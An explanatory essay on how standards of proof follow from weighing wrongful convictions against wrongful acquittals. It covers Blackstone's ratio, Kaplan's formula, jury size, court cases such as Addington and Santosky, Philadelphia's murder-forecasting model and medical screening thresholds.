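Each name stands for the value of that outcome. The first difference is how much better it is to acquit an innocent defendant than to convict him, and the second is how much better it is to convict a guilty defendant than to acquit him.

Erik Lillquist, a law professor, tried some values in 2002. He gave a rightful acquittal 0, because it leaves things as they should be, and a rightful conviction 1, as the best outcome. He gave a wrongful acquittal −1, the reverse of a rightful conviction, and a wrongful conviction −10. The first difference is then 0 − (−10) = 10 and the second is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the threshold is 10/12, or 83 per cent. A wrongful conviction is still ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but a juror can convict on weaker evidence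 than Kaplan's formula requires, because acquitting a guilty person now does harm as well as losing the benefit of convicting him.

Small changes to these values can move the threshold a long way. If a rightful conviction is worth 9 instead of 1, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. If a rightful conviction is worth nothing and a rightful acquittal is worth 10, it rises to 95 per cent. Laudan and Saunders collected other writers' proposals, all of which treated a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and found that they gave thresholds from 55 to 95 per cent. They thought some plausible values would put it below 50 per cent.

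The ten-to-one ratio has less meaning here than it seems to. If we subtract 10 from each of Lillquist's values, they become −10, −9, −11 and −20. The differences between them stay the same, so the threshold is still 83 per cent, but a wrongful conviction now looks less than twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal. DeKay compares the problem to temperature. Calling 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10 makes no sense, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Physicists have a temperature scale with a true zero, but DeKay sees almost no chance of finding one for good and bad outcomes.

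The ten therefore fixes a threshold only if it compares differences, so that convicting an innocent person instead of acquitting him is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty person instead of convicting him. Pi and colleagues argue that this is the natural reading. They say the harm of a wrongful conviction is just the lost benefit of a rightful acquittal, so Tribe's formula counts the same thing twice and Kaplan's is correct. Their argument works for anyone who had those differences in mind when choosing the number. But nothing in Blackstone's sentence shows that he did, and a person who thinks like Lillquist would still get 83 per cent.

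Laudan and Saunders proposed to measure the differences directly, by asking jurors how much they would pay to turn a wrongful acquittal into a rightful conviction, or a wrongful conviction into a rightful acquittal. Jellema doubts that this would settle anything, because people's answers vary so much. In a 1981 study that he cites, some people's stated values implied a surprisingly low standard for criminal trials, and some of them changed their values when the researchers pointed this out. Jellema thinks such revision is reasonable, and recommends adjusting the values and the threshold until they fit each other. But then people no longer settle the harm ratio before the threshold, since they choose the ratio partly because they like the threshold it produces.

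In some cases no threshold exists. Kaplan noted that jurors may find the penalty so severe that they would rather acquit even a guilty defendant, however strong the evidence. Tribe worried that there might be two thresholds. The harm of a mistake may depend on how strong the evidence was, since jailing an innocent man on thin evidence seems worse than jailing him on evidence that would have fooled anyone. If the harms change in a straight line with the probability of guilt, the condition for convicting becomes a quadratic, which can equal zero at two points. DeKay showed that this one equals zero only once between 0 and 100 per cent. Its parabola starts below zero, where the defendant is certainly innocent, and ends above zero, where he is certainly guilty, so it can cross only once in between.

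### Two courts with the same threshold

None of this determines how many mistakes of each kind a court will make. Suppose that two courts each try 1,000 people and convict when the probability of guilt is above 91 per cent. Suppose also that their probabilities are accurate, so that 80 per cent of the defendants with an 80 per cent probability of guilt are guilty.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
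| Defendants and their probability of guilt | 600 at 99%, 300 at 80%, 100 at 10% | 900 at 95%, 100 at 10% |
| Convicted | 600 | 900 |
| Innocent people convicted | 6 | 45 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 250 | 10 |
| Guilty acquitted for each innocent convicted | about 42 | about 0.2 |

Court A convicts its 600 strongest cases, and 1 per cent of those defendants are innocent. It acquits 240 guilty defendants from the middle group and 10 from the weakest. Court B has no middle group. It convicts 900 people, of whom 5 per cent are innocent, and frees only 10 guilty ones. Both courts follow Kaplan's rule perfectly, using Blackstone's harm ratio, but Court A frees about forty-two guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, while Court B convicts more than four innocent people for every guilty person it frees.

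To reach a ratio of ten wrongful acquittals to one wrongful conviction, Court B would have to acquit about 303 of the defendants in its 900 strong cases, freeing 288 more guilty people to spare 15 innocent ones. If a wrongful conviction does ten units of harm and a wrongful acquittal does one, the court's total harm would rise from 460 units to about 600. To reach the same ratio, Court A would have to convict about 68 people whose guilt is only 80 per cent probable, and its total would rise from 310 to about 390. A court that aims for ten errors of one kind to one of the other can therefore do more harm, even when harm is weighted by Blackstone's ten to one. DeKay concludes that the mistake is to want a particular ratio of errors, and that there is nothing wrong with thresholds.

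Even so, if a court raises its threshold and nothing else changes, it cannot convict more innocent people or acquit fewer guilty ones. DeKay points out that Justice Harlan claimed only this in *Winship*, although later writers accused him of thinking that the criminal standard guarantees more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions.

The example also assumes that jurors estimate probabilities accurately, which they may not. Pi and colleagues note that judges keep some relevant evidence from the jury because it might mislead or prejudice them, so jurors may be more or less sure of guilt than the full facts would justify. Lillquist made up a table of 100 defendants to show how much such errors could matter. With a 70 per cent threshold, his court convicts 3 innocent people and acquits 44 guilty ones. With a 90 per cent threshold, it convicts 1 innocent person and acquits 68 guilty ones.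 Pi and colleagues find his numbers hard to believe. His jurors are only 5 per cent sure of the guilt of one group of seven defendants, yet four of the seven are guilty. If jurors were that badly wrong, the one-in-eleven limit would not protect defendants.

Guilty pleas can produce a similar gap. Pi and colleagues imagine a prosecutor who charges 100 people on strong evidence, of whom 91 are guilty and plead guilty. The other nine are innocent, insist on a trial and lose, so every conviction at trial is wrong. Pi and colleagues say the overall result still satisfies the ten-to-one ratio, but they are comparing guilty people punished with innocent people punished. Blackstone's ratio counts guilty people who escape, and none do in this example, so the error count ratio is zero to nine.

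Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes the more basic objection that the usual reasoning about standards of proof ignores how people behave before anyone goes to court. Like Epps, he considers the effect on crime, but he adds that a low standard deters people from harmless or useful conduct that might look like an offence. Doctors may avoid high-risk patients, for example, if a court could easily mistake bad luck for negligence. Kaplow would set the threshold by weighing these effects, and thinks the traditional standards rest on "age-old dicta". Kaplan's formula takes the defendants as given, which a juror has to do but a legislature does not.

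### Jury size and hung juries

The number of jurors also affects the errors. *Juries in flux* (Parisi and Singh, 2025) models this mathematically. Each juror in the model judges the strength of the evidence with some random error, compares it with the standard of proof and votes independently. The verdict must be unanimous, as the US Supreme Court has required for felony convictions since 2020.

If each juror independently has a 95 per cent chance of voting to convict a particular guilty defendant, a jury of six will convict unanimously 74 per cent of the time and a jury of twelve 54 per cent of the time. If the evidence against an innocent defendant is so misleading that each juror has an even chance of voting to convict, a jury of six will convict him 1.6 per cent of the time and a jury of twelve about 0.02 per cent. These figures exaggerate the effect of jury size, because real jurors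 hear the same misleading witness and persuade one another.

Larger juries also fail to agree more often, and the effect of a hung jury depends on what the prosecutor does next. Parisi and Singh cite research on cases from the late 1990s in which at most about a third of hung juries led to a second trial. Second juries convicted 69 per cent of the defendants they tried. If there is no second trial and no plea bargain, the defendant goes free, as he would after an acquittal. Adding jurors then works like raising the standard of proof, since it protects more innocent defendants and frees more guilty ones. A state that cuts its juries from twelve to six would need a higher standard of proof to keep the same balance. Twenty-eight states have reduced the size of some of their juries since 1898.

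Parisi and Singh then compared each state's juries with the ratio its courts quote. Alaska's courts quote one to one and Wyoming's a hundred to one, although both states use twelve jurors for felonies and six for misdemeanours, and judges' instructions on reasonable doubt are fairly uniform across the country. They conclude that many states cannot deliver the ratios they declare. They disclose that one of them had advised Florida's attorney general in a case in which a defendant unsuccessfully claimed the right to a jury of twelve.

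Parisi and Singh's conclusion depends on reading the declared ratio in yet another way, as the chance that a guilty defendant is acquitted divided by the chance that an innocent one is convicted. Suppose those chances are 10 per cent and 1 per cent. If 900 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, the court frees 90 guilty people and convicts one innocent person. If only 100 are guilty, it frees 10 guilty people and convicts 9 innocent ones. The ratio of the chances is ten to one in both cases, but the ratio of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted is 90 to 1 in the first and 10 to 9 in the second.

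State judges probably did not mean the ratio in this sense. Alaska's "one" comes from Harlan's "far worse", so Alaska and Wyoming may differ less than their ratios do. The inconsistency within each state is more convincing, because a state that quotes one ratio for every crime but uses half as many jurors for misdemeanours gives the two groups of defendants different protection.

### Should judges tell jurors the number?

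Pi and colleagues (Parisi worked on both papers) want judges to state the standard of proof as a percentage. American courts mostly refuse to define reasonable doubt, and people understand it very differently. In one survey that Pi and colleagues cite, 21 judges put it at 100 per cent, 31 at 95, 56 at 90, 14 at 80 and one at 50. By Kaplan's formula, a standard of 80 per cent implies that a wrongful conviction is four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and 95 per cent implies that it is nineteen times as bad. No finite ratio of harms gives 100 per cent. Mock jurors vary even more, from below 50 per cent to complete certainty, so two defendants could face the same evidence and get different verdicts because their jurors understood reasonable doubt differently.

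The main evidence for stating standards of proof as numbers comes from an experiment that Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton published in 1985. Mock jurors all considered the same case, each under one of three standards, given either in the usual legal wording or as a percentage. The table shows how often they found against the defendant.

| Standard | Legal wording | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | 31% | 66% |
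| Clear and convincing evidence | 38% | 52% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 43% | 31% |

With the legal wording, the differences between standards were too small to be statistically significant, and they ran the wrong way, with the strictest standard producing the most verdicts against the defendant. With percentages, stricter standards produced fewer verdicts against the defendant. Giving jurors both the wording and the percentage did not work. The researchers thought this might be because the wording came first.

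The experiment shows that jurors respond to a number, but not that those who hear "91 per cent" will convict at 91 per cent. Pi and colleagues accept that people handle probabilities badly, and suggest correcting for it. If jurors apply only nine-tenths of the figure they hear, a court that wants 80 per cent should tell them 89. This correction fails for Blackstone's ratio, because a court that wanted 91 per cent would have to tell them 101.

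Pi and colleagues would take the number from the ratios that state courts already quote, which they regard as binding precedent. They updated Volokh's list and applied Kaplan's formula to it. Some of the ratios had changed since 1997, including Georgia's, which Volokh listed at ten and is now one. The formula gives 83 per cent for Alabama, 90 for California and 98 for Idaho, whose courts say "many". It gives only 50 per cent for Georgia, Alaska and the many other states that follow Harlan. Pi and colleagues correctly label these figures lower bounds, but a judge who gave a jury the 50 per cent figure would be describing the balance of probabilities, the standard that *Winship* ruled out for criminal cases.

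Lillquist defends vague instructions, arguing that the threshold should vary with the harms in each case and that a vague phrase lets jurors adjust it. Pi and colleagues reply that mock jurors disagree widely even about the same case, so they cannot all be finding the right threshold for it. They add that judges can account for the details of a case at sentencing. The Supreme Court also rejected case-by-case standards in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), saying that courts must set the standard in advance so that everyone knows how it divides the risk of error.

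Tribe opposed giving jurors a numerical standard, and thought that mathematics conflicts with other values of a trial even where it would make verdicts more accurate. He also worried that such a standard would bring more statistics into court and that jurors would misuse them. If a prosecutor showed that killers are slightly more often left-handed than other people, and the defendant was left-handed, a juror who is bad at statistics might give this far too much weight. Pi and colleagues answer that statistical evidence has become common anyway, that opposing lawyers and expert witnesses can correct such mistakes, and that a court could exclude statistics and still state the standard as a percentage.

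Tribe also feared that reasoning with probabilities would undermine the presumption of innocence, because jurors would have to choose a starting figure for guilt before hearing any evidence. Pi and colleagues reply that jurors start with some hunch anyway, and that a judge who talks about it openly could tell them to start low and to ignore the defendant's race or religion.

Tribe's remaining objection concerns respect for the accused. He thought the instruction to acquit on any reasonable doubt showed that respect "by refusing to sacrifice him to the interests of others", whereas a court that set a number would announce how many such sacrifices it is willing to make. Pi and colleagues point out that reasonable doubt has always allowed for some error, since it replaced an older standard under which any doubt was enough to acquit. They also think few defendants would mind the indignity if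 it improved their chances, and in the 1985 experiment the percentage did cut verdicts against the defendant from 43 to 31 per cent. This answers the objection well for the defendant, but less well for the juror. A juror who is 95 per cent sure of guilt, and who thinks the remaining 5 per cent is a reasonable doubt, must now acquit, but under a 91 per cent threshold the judge would be telling her to convict.

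## Courts that weigh the two errors differently

Most legal disputes are not criminal, and courts settle most of these on the balance of probabilities, a threshold of about 50 per cent. By Kaplan's formula, a court would choose this standard if it considered the two errors equally bad, and Ross suggests reading it that way. On this reading, wrongly holding an employer liable for negligence is as bad as wrongly denying an injured employee compensation.

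Equal weights suit a dispute over a garden hedge, where a court has no reason to favour either neighbour. Ross is less sure they suit other civil cases. Courts may use the same standard to decide whether to remove a child from the family home, and it isn't obvious that leaving a child with abusive parents is exactly as bad as taking one away needlessly. In a pollution case, missing a polluter may do much more damage than making a careful company clean up more than necessary.

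### Committing someone to a mental hospital

Chief Justice Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, described three main standards of proof in American law. In an ordinary suit over money, society has little stake in who wins, so the two sides share the risk of error "in roughly equal fashion". In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of that risk. Courts usually call the standard between these two "clear and convincing evidence". They had already used it, or something close to it, for accusations of fraud and for deporting people or taking away their citizenship.

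Texas had committed Frank Addington to mental hospitals ten times, three of them indefinitely, when police arrested him in December 1975 for threatening his mother. She asked a court to commit him again. At the trial he admitted he was mentally ill but denied he was dangerous. Two psychiatrists thought he probably was. The judge told the jurors to rely on "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, and they found that he needed to be in hospital. Addington appealed, arguing that the state should have had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought the balance of probabilities would have been enough.

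The US Supreme Court rejected both positions. Everyone behaves oddly at times, Burger wrote, and under the lower standard a jury might commit someone because of a few isolated incidents. Being locked up by mistake could hurt a patient far more than a mistaken release could hurt the state, so the patient should not have to share the risk equally with the state.

Burger also held that the "full force" of the preference for letting the guilty go free did not apply. The state was not punishing Addington, and a mistaken commitment would probably be noticed, because doctors would go on observing the patient and family and friends would ask questions. Releasing a person who needed treatment would also harm that person. A guilty man who is acquitted at least escapes punishment, but someone with a severe untreated illness is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma". Finally, Burger doubted that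 a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, because psychiatric diagnosis relies so much on impressions.

The points about correcting mistakes and about untreated illness concern how bad each error is, and they are good reasons for a lower harm ratio if hospitals do find their mistakes. Burger offered no figures on that. The point about uncertainty is weaker, because in Kaplan's formula the threshold depends on the harms, and poor evidence does not lower it. If committing a healthy person were ten times as bad as releasing an ill one, and psychiatrists could never be more than 80 per cent sure, no one should be committed. Burger replied that many patients "desperately in need" would then go without care, but the harm ratio already includes that harm.

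*Clear but Unconvincing*, a later article on the case, argues that the U.S. Supreme Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left experts and the legislature to deal with the unreliability of psychiatric opinion. The Court instead accepted a lower standard for one group in *Jones v. United States* (1983), allowing states to commit people indefinitely on the balance of probabilities after a criminal court had acquitted them by reason of insanity. It reasoned that the criminal act, proved beyond reasonable doubt, was itself a sign of danger, and that a hearing within fifty days would give anyone who had recovered a chance of release.

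### Ending parents' rights

In 1973 and 1974 New York officials took three children from John and Annie Santosky, the youngest when he was three days old, and placed them in foster care. In 1978 the officials asked a court for the second time to end the couple's parental rights permanently. New York law required proof only on the balance of probabilities, and this time the officials won. After the removals, the Santoskys had two more children, whom the state left with them. At the U.S. Supreme Court, the state's side agreed, when asked, that it was calling the couple unfit to raise the three older children but not the two younger ones.

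In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that a state needs at least clear and convincing evidence to end a parent's rights. Justice Blackmun, who had found the ten-to-one weighting reasonable in the case about five-person juries, wrote that ending a fit parent's rights destroys a family permanently, whereas wrongly declining to end a parent's rights usually leaves the child in foster care, in "an uneasy status quo", and officials can gather more evidence and try again. He called it "constitutionally intolerable" to split the risk almost equally between such different outcomes, and added that New York already required clear and convincing evidence to prove a traffic offence.

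Blackmun also gave reasons to expect mistakes. The agency's caseworkers both investigate the family and testify against it, the parents are often poor, and terms such as "planning for the future of the child" leave judges a lot of room to apply their own idea of a good family. These reasons concern how often courts will err, not how bad the errors are.

His argument from permanence supports a higher standard than the Court chose. He called commitment to a hospital, deportation and findings of juvenile delinquency reversible, at least to a degree. If permanence raises the standard, ending a parent's rights should require more certainty than any of these. Yet the Court chose the same standard as for commitment, while a finding of delinquency requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Part of the reason is again practical, since something like a lack of affection is hard to prove. States may set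 a higher standard, and Congress had already required proof beyond reasonable doubt for Native American families in 1978, because it considered the loss of a child at least as great a penalty as a criminal one.

Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the majority had singled out one rule in a system that, taken as a whole, treated parents fairly. Blackmun answered that lawyers and hearings bring information before the judge, but only the standard of proof sets how sure the judge must be.

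### What judges take the phrases to mean

Burger admitted that nobody knew whether jurors could tell the three standards apart, and he suspected that the middle one was the hardest to grasp. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey that asked 124 American trial judges, nearly all from state courts, to express six legal phrases as percentages. The judges gave the three standards different numbers. The last column below applies Kaplan's formula to their average answers.

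| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average | Implied harm of wrongful action, if wrongful inaction counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief police stop | 42% | 0.7 |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 50% | 1.0 |
| Balance of probabilities | Most civil cases | 54% | 1.2 |
| Substantial probability | Jail before trial | 55% | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Commitment, ending parental rights | 73% | 2.8 |
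| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% | 9.1 |

The judges' figure for reasonable doubt implies that a wrongful conviction is about nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. This is close to Blackstone's ratio of ten, although the judges were not asked about him. Surveys of judges published in 1971 and 1982 found almost the same figure. Clear and convincing evidence implies a ratio of less than three, so on these numbers the law protects an innocent defendant about three times as strongly as a healthy person whom the state wants to commit.

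The averages for the police standards are less reliable. Probable cause does not legally require an officer to be more likely right than wrong, but the judges put it almost level with the civil standard. They also disagreed widely about probable cause, and even more about reasonable suspicion, so the legality of a search could depend on the judge.

An appeals court in Washington, D.C., used such a survey to decide a case. The only evidence that a boy had taken part in a robbery was the victim's identification, and she rated her certainty as seven or eight out of ten. The court threw out the finding of guilt by two votes to one, saying that very few judges, if any, would accept 80 per cent as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The dissenting judge called the attempt to put a number on reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The majority's reading of the 1971 survey was strange, because about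 a third of the judges in it had given exactly 80 per cent.

### Harm that has not happened yet

A jury in a robbery trial decides whether something happened, but Addington's jury had to judge what he might do. When the state acts to prevent harm, one of the main arguments for a high standard of proof loses its force. Ross argues that convicting someone means blaming them, and that the community will not accept the blame unless the evidence is strong enough for them to believe the person is guilty. Forcing someone into quarantine blames nobody, so in his view it may be acceptable at a 50 per cent chance of infection if the disease is deadly enough.

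Some writers have therefore reversed Blackstone's ratio. The psychologist John Monahan suggested in 1977 that it might be better to commit ten harmless people for three days than to free one person who would kill someone in that time. Wrongful inaction would then be ten times as bad as wrongful action, and Kaplan's formula would give a threshold of 9 per cent.

Jellema tries this ratio on an imaginary law that lets courts send repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years. He also counts some harm in detaining the right person, who loses his freedom for a crime he hasn't committed. The threshold comes out at about 10 per cent, which he rejects as far too low because two years is much longer than three days and most violence isn't murder. When he instead treats a needless detention as 70 per cent as bad as a missed offender, the threshold is about 50 per cent. For a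 two-year detention that would prevent only a minor assault, he thinks ten to one in Blackstone's direction could be reasonable, which puts the threshold at 91 per cent. So the weights can reverse within a single law, depending on how long the detention lasts and which crime the court fears.

People disagree about how to weigh the two errors even for a single measure. In a study that Jellema cites, Nicholas Scurich and Richard John asked psychiatrists and former mental patients about physical restraints in hospitals. The typical psychiatrist thought that failing to restrain a patient who needed it was as bad as restraining seven who did not. The typical former patient thought that one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to use a necessary one. By Kaplan's formula, the psychiatrist should restrain a patient when the probability that restraint is needed is above about 13 per cent,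 and the former patient only when it is above 99 per cent. Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus for a court to adopt. Each group gave more weight to the error that it had more reason to fear, so an official who wants a ratio from a survey must first decide whom to ask.

The wording of a law can also make its threshold seem higher than it is. Some American laws have required proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" that someone is "likely" to do harm. A court might meet that standard by being very sure that the risk is 50 per cent. The legal scholar Fredrick Vars calculated that, with one real assessment method, a predicted risk of 65 per cent would give 90 per cent confidence that the true risk was above 50. Another legal scholar, Christopher Slobogin, thinks such a standard may be a "sleight of hand", because the demanding phrase applies to confidence in the forecast and the risk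 itself can be modest. The same is true of Addington's case, in which the evidence had to be clear and convincing but the psychiatrists said only that he was "probably" dangerous.

The burden of proof can also shift to the offender. Under a 2003 law, courts in England and Wales could sentence "dangerous" offenders to prison until they showed that they were safe to release. In its first two years, more than 3,000 people received this sentence, which had no release date. Parliament later abolished it.

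### Philadelphia's ten to one

In 2005 Philadelphia's probation and parole department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of its probationers and parolees would kill. The department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer was responsible for 150 to 200 of them. It wanted to give more attention to the few who were most dangerous, without sending anyone back to prison because of a forecast.

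*Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes how the department chose its ratio. When the researchers pressed administrators to compare the two errors, the administrators generally agreed that missing a future killer was about ten times as bad as wrongly labeling someone a future killer. This is Blackstone's ratio with the errors reversed. False alarms did not worry the administrators much, since they led only to closer supervision and extra services, which might be useful anyway.

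The study used records of about 66,000 cases and counted someone as a killer if prosecutors charged them with murder or attempted murder within two years. Only about one in a hundred met that description, so a forecast that nobody would kill would be right 99 per cent of the time but useless. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did little better. It picked out two people among 30,000 as future killers, and one of them met the description.

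Berk's team instead used random forests, a method that builds hundreds of decision trees from random samples of past cases and uses the trees' most common forecast. By changing the share of killers in each sample, they could make the model flag more or fewer people as likely killers. They tested the model on cases they had not used to build it.

| | Later charged | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast to kill** | 147 | 2,193 |
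| **Not forecast to kill** | 198 | 30,652 |

The forecasts flagged 43 per cent of the people whom prosecutors later charged and 7 per cent of everyone else. Because killers were so rare, only 6 per cent of the people flagged were later charged, and the rest counted as false alarms. A few of these flags may have been correct, since fewer than half of the city's murders seem to have led to an arrest.

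False alarms outnumbered missed killers by eleven to one, and by 9.5 to one in the sample the team had used to build the forecasts. Berk and colleagues took the second figure to be close to the administrators' ten. But that ten was a ratio of harms, and the team compared it with a ratio of error counts. If a missed killer counts as ten units of harm and a false alarm as one, the forecasts' errors on the test cases add up to 4,173 units. Marking nobody would have missed all 345 killers, for a total of 3,450 units, so by the administrators' own weights the department would have done better without the forecasts.

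With a harm ratio of ten, the team would have marked only people with at least a one-in-eleven chance of a charge, but the people it marked had an average chance of one in sixteen. The forecasts were worth using only if missing a killer was at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. That is not the ratio the administrators gave, though they might well have accepted it, given how little a false alarm worried them. The calculation also assumes that closer supervision would have prevented every murder the forecasts correctly predicted, and Berk and colleagues said that nobody yet knew whether it would prevent any.

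The department set up a special unit for the people the forecasts flagged. Each officer supervised fewer than twenty of them, and the unit offered help with therapy, health and job skills. Some committed new crimes before the help could start, and others became victims, including two parolees who were shot dead.

City judges soon asked for the forecasts too, to help decide who should get bail. A false alarm would then mean jail instead of an extra appointment, so the administrators' weights would no longer apply, even if the forecasts were just as accurate. Berk and colleagues accepted that many people would find so many false alarms unacceptable as grounds for punishment or further restraint, but pointed out that judges were already making such forecasts in their heads, with errors that nobody measured. With a statistical forecast, citizens could at least argue about the weights and about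 whether to include race, which improved accuracy only slightly.

The department later extended the approach. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk*, the department had previously seen most people for 20 to 30 minutes a month, whatever their risk. The National Reentry Resource Center's *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* describes a successor that sorted adult probationers by risk and also took into account how serious each kind of error was. Governing's *Crime-Prediction Software Guiding Parole Reform in States* reported that Baltimore also adopted Berk's software.

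Officials who use such forecasts have reason to fear releasing a dangerous person more than holding a harmless one. The Pennsylvania Gazette gives the example of Michael Eric Ballard, who killed four people after a parole board released him. A hundred other offenders might have killed no one if released, but nobody writes about the harmless man who stayed in prison, and keeping him there prevents anyone from learning that he was harmless.

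Similar tools have since become common in sentencing and detention decisions, and the weights they give to each error are often hidden. Police in Durham, England, used one called HART, whose designers treated underestimating a person's risk as worse than overestimating it. Experts often tell a court only that someone is "high risk". Whether a 50 per cent chance of violence counts as high depends on how bad each error is, and the court may not know that someone else has already made that judgement. Jellema reports that judges who hear the label almost always impose some preventive measure, so in practice the tool's designers have often chosen the threshold for imposing one.

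## Medical screening: accepting many false alarms to find one disease

Philadelphia's administrators would rather watch ten harmless people closely than overlook one future killer. Doctors who screen people without symptoms usually also prefer false alarms to missed cases. Here, wrongful action means giving a healthy person a test or treatment she did not need, and wrongful inaction means missing a disease. Most doctors and patients consider a miss much worse, because an undetected cancer can kill, while the needless step is often just another scan or a small tissue sample.

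Medicine does not always accept so many false alarms. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with lung cancer. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor wants to be almost certain a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving the drugs, a standard of proof closer to a criminal court's.

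### The treatment threshold

Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, turned this reasoning into a formula in a 1975 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked how likely a disease must be for treating it and leaving it alone to be equally good choices. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits them with bringing this threshold idea into clinical decisions.

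As *The threshold model revisited* sets out, the model gives a value to each of four outcomes: treating a sick person, treating a healthy one, leaving a sick person untreated and leaving a healthy one alone. The benefit of treatment, *B*, is how much better off a sick person is with treatment than without it. The harm, *H*, is how much worse off a healthy person is with treatment than without it. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

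*H* / (*H* + *B*).

This is Kaplan's formula, with *H* replacing the harm of a wrongful conviction and *B* replacing the harm of a wrongful acquittal. Because *B* and *H* are differences between outcomes, the medical version avoids the arbitrary zero that DeKay found in the legal one.

Doctors can sometimes measure these quantities. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives one patient in a hundred a stroke or serious bleeding. If a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, the drug's benefit equals its harm for a patient with a 10 per cent risk, because it lowers that risk by 1 percentage point. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5 per cent. Someone still has to judge how bad a heart attack is compared with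 the side effects, but a clinical trial can measure the drug's effects. Courts have no comparable evidence about the effects of convicting guilty or innocent people.

### Nine needless biopsies for one cancer

The statistician Andrew Vickers and his co-author Elkin extended the idea in 2006 with decision curve analysis, a way to judge whether a test does more good than harm. The usual example is prostate cancer. A blood test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. A high level can mean cancer, but an enlarged prostate or a hard bicycle ride can also raise it. Doctors generally advise a man with a high level to have a biopsy, which takes small samples of tissue. Only a few such men have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment.

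Suppose a doctor would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. She orders a biopsy when the risk is above 10 per cent, and for men at that threshold she accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found. Vickers and colleagues read this as a judgement that missing a cancer is nine times worse than doing a needless biopsy. Most men she sends for a biopsy will be above the threshold, so she can expect to do fewer than nine needless biopsies per cancer overall.

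The same conversion works for any threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies it to a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20 per cent or more, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

| Decision | Decision threshold | Harm of missing a case, if needless action counts as 1 |
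|---|---|---|
| Skin biopsy, for a patient very worried about cancer | 2% | 49 |
| Prostate biopsy, for the doctor above | 10% | 9 |
| Prostate biopsy, highest threshold that Vickers and colleagues think reasonable | 20% | 4 |
| Criminal conviction at Blackstone's ratio | 91% | 0.1 |

The threshold for a skin biopsy is low because the procedure is quick and fairly safe. A prostate biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The threshold also depends on the patient, since a man with school-age children may want a biopsy at a lower risk of cancer than an older man who dislikes invasive procedures.

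Decision curve analysis uses the harm ratio as an exchange rate. Vickers and colleagues compare this to calculating the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. In a group of 1,000 men with a high PSA level, 100 have high-grade cancer, and a second test catches 40 per cent of the cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of the other men. If only the men who test positive have a biopsy, 40 cancers are found and 90 men have needless biopsies. At a ratio of nine needless biopsies to one cancer, the net benefit is the number of cancers found minus a ninth of the needless biopsies, which is 40 minus 10, or 30.

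| Policy | Cancers found | Needless biopsies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy every man | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Biopsy men with a positive second test | 40 | 90 | 30 |

The second test misses 60 cancers but is still the best policy at this exchange rate, because it avoids 810 needless biopsies. For a man who would accept nineteen needless biopsies to find one cancer, a biopsy for everyone is better, with a net benefit of about 53 cancers compared with 35 for the second test. The best policy changes at 13.5 needless biopsies per cancer found, so two men with the same blood result could reasonably make different choices.

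### Why most alarms are false

In that example one man in ten had the disease. Screening usually looks for much rarer diseases, for which even a good test raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a health service tests 100,000 people for a disease that one person in a thousand has. The test catches 90 per cent of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of those who are not (its specificity).

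| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| **All clear** | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 people who get an alarm, only 90 are ill. The test's predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, is therefore 1.8 per cent, or about one in 56. There are 999 healthy people for every ill one, so the 5 per cent of healthy people who get a false alarm far outnumber the 90 per cent of ill people who get a correct one. An all-clear is wrong only about once in 9,500 times.

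In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity,

predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / [*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*)].

Raising the test's sensitivity to 100 per cent, so that it catches every case, increases the predictive value only to 2 per cent, while raising its specificity to 99 per cent increases it to 8 per cent. If one person in ten had the disease, the original test would have a predictive value of 67 per cent. A machine that checked its orders for illegality would also raise mostly false alarms if unlawful orders were rare.

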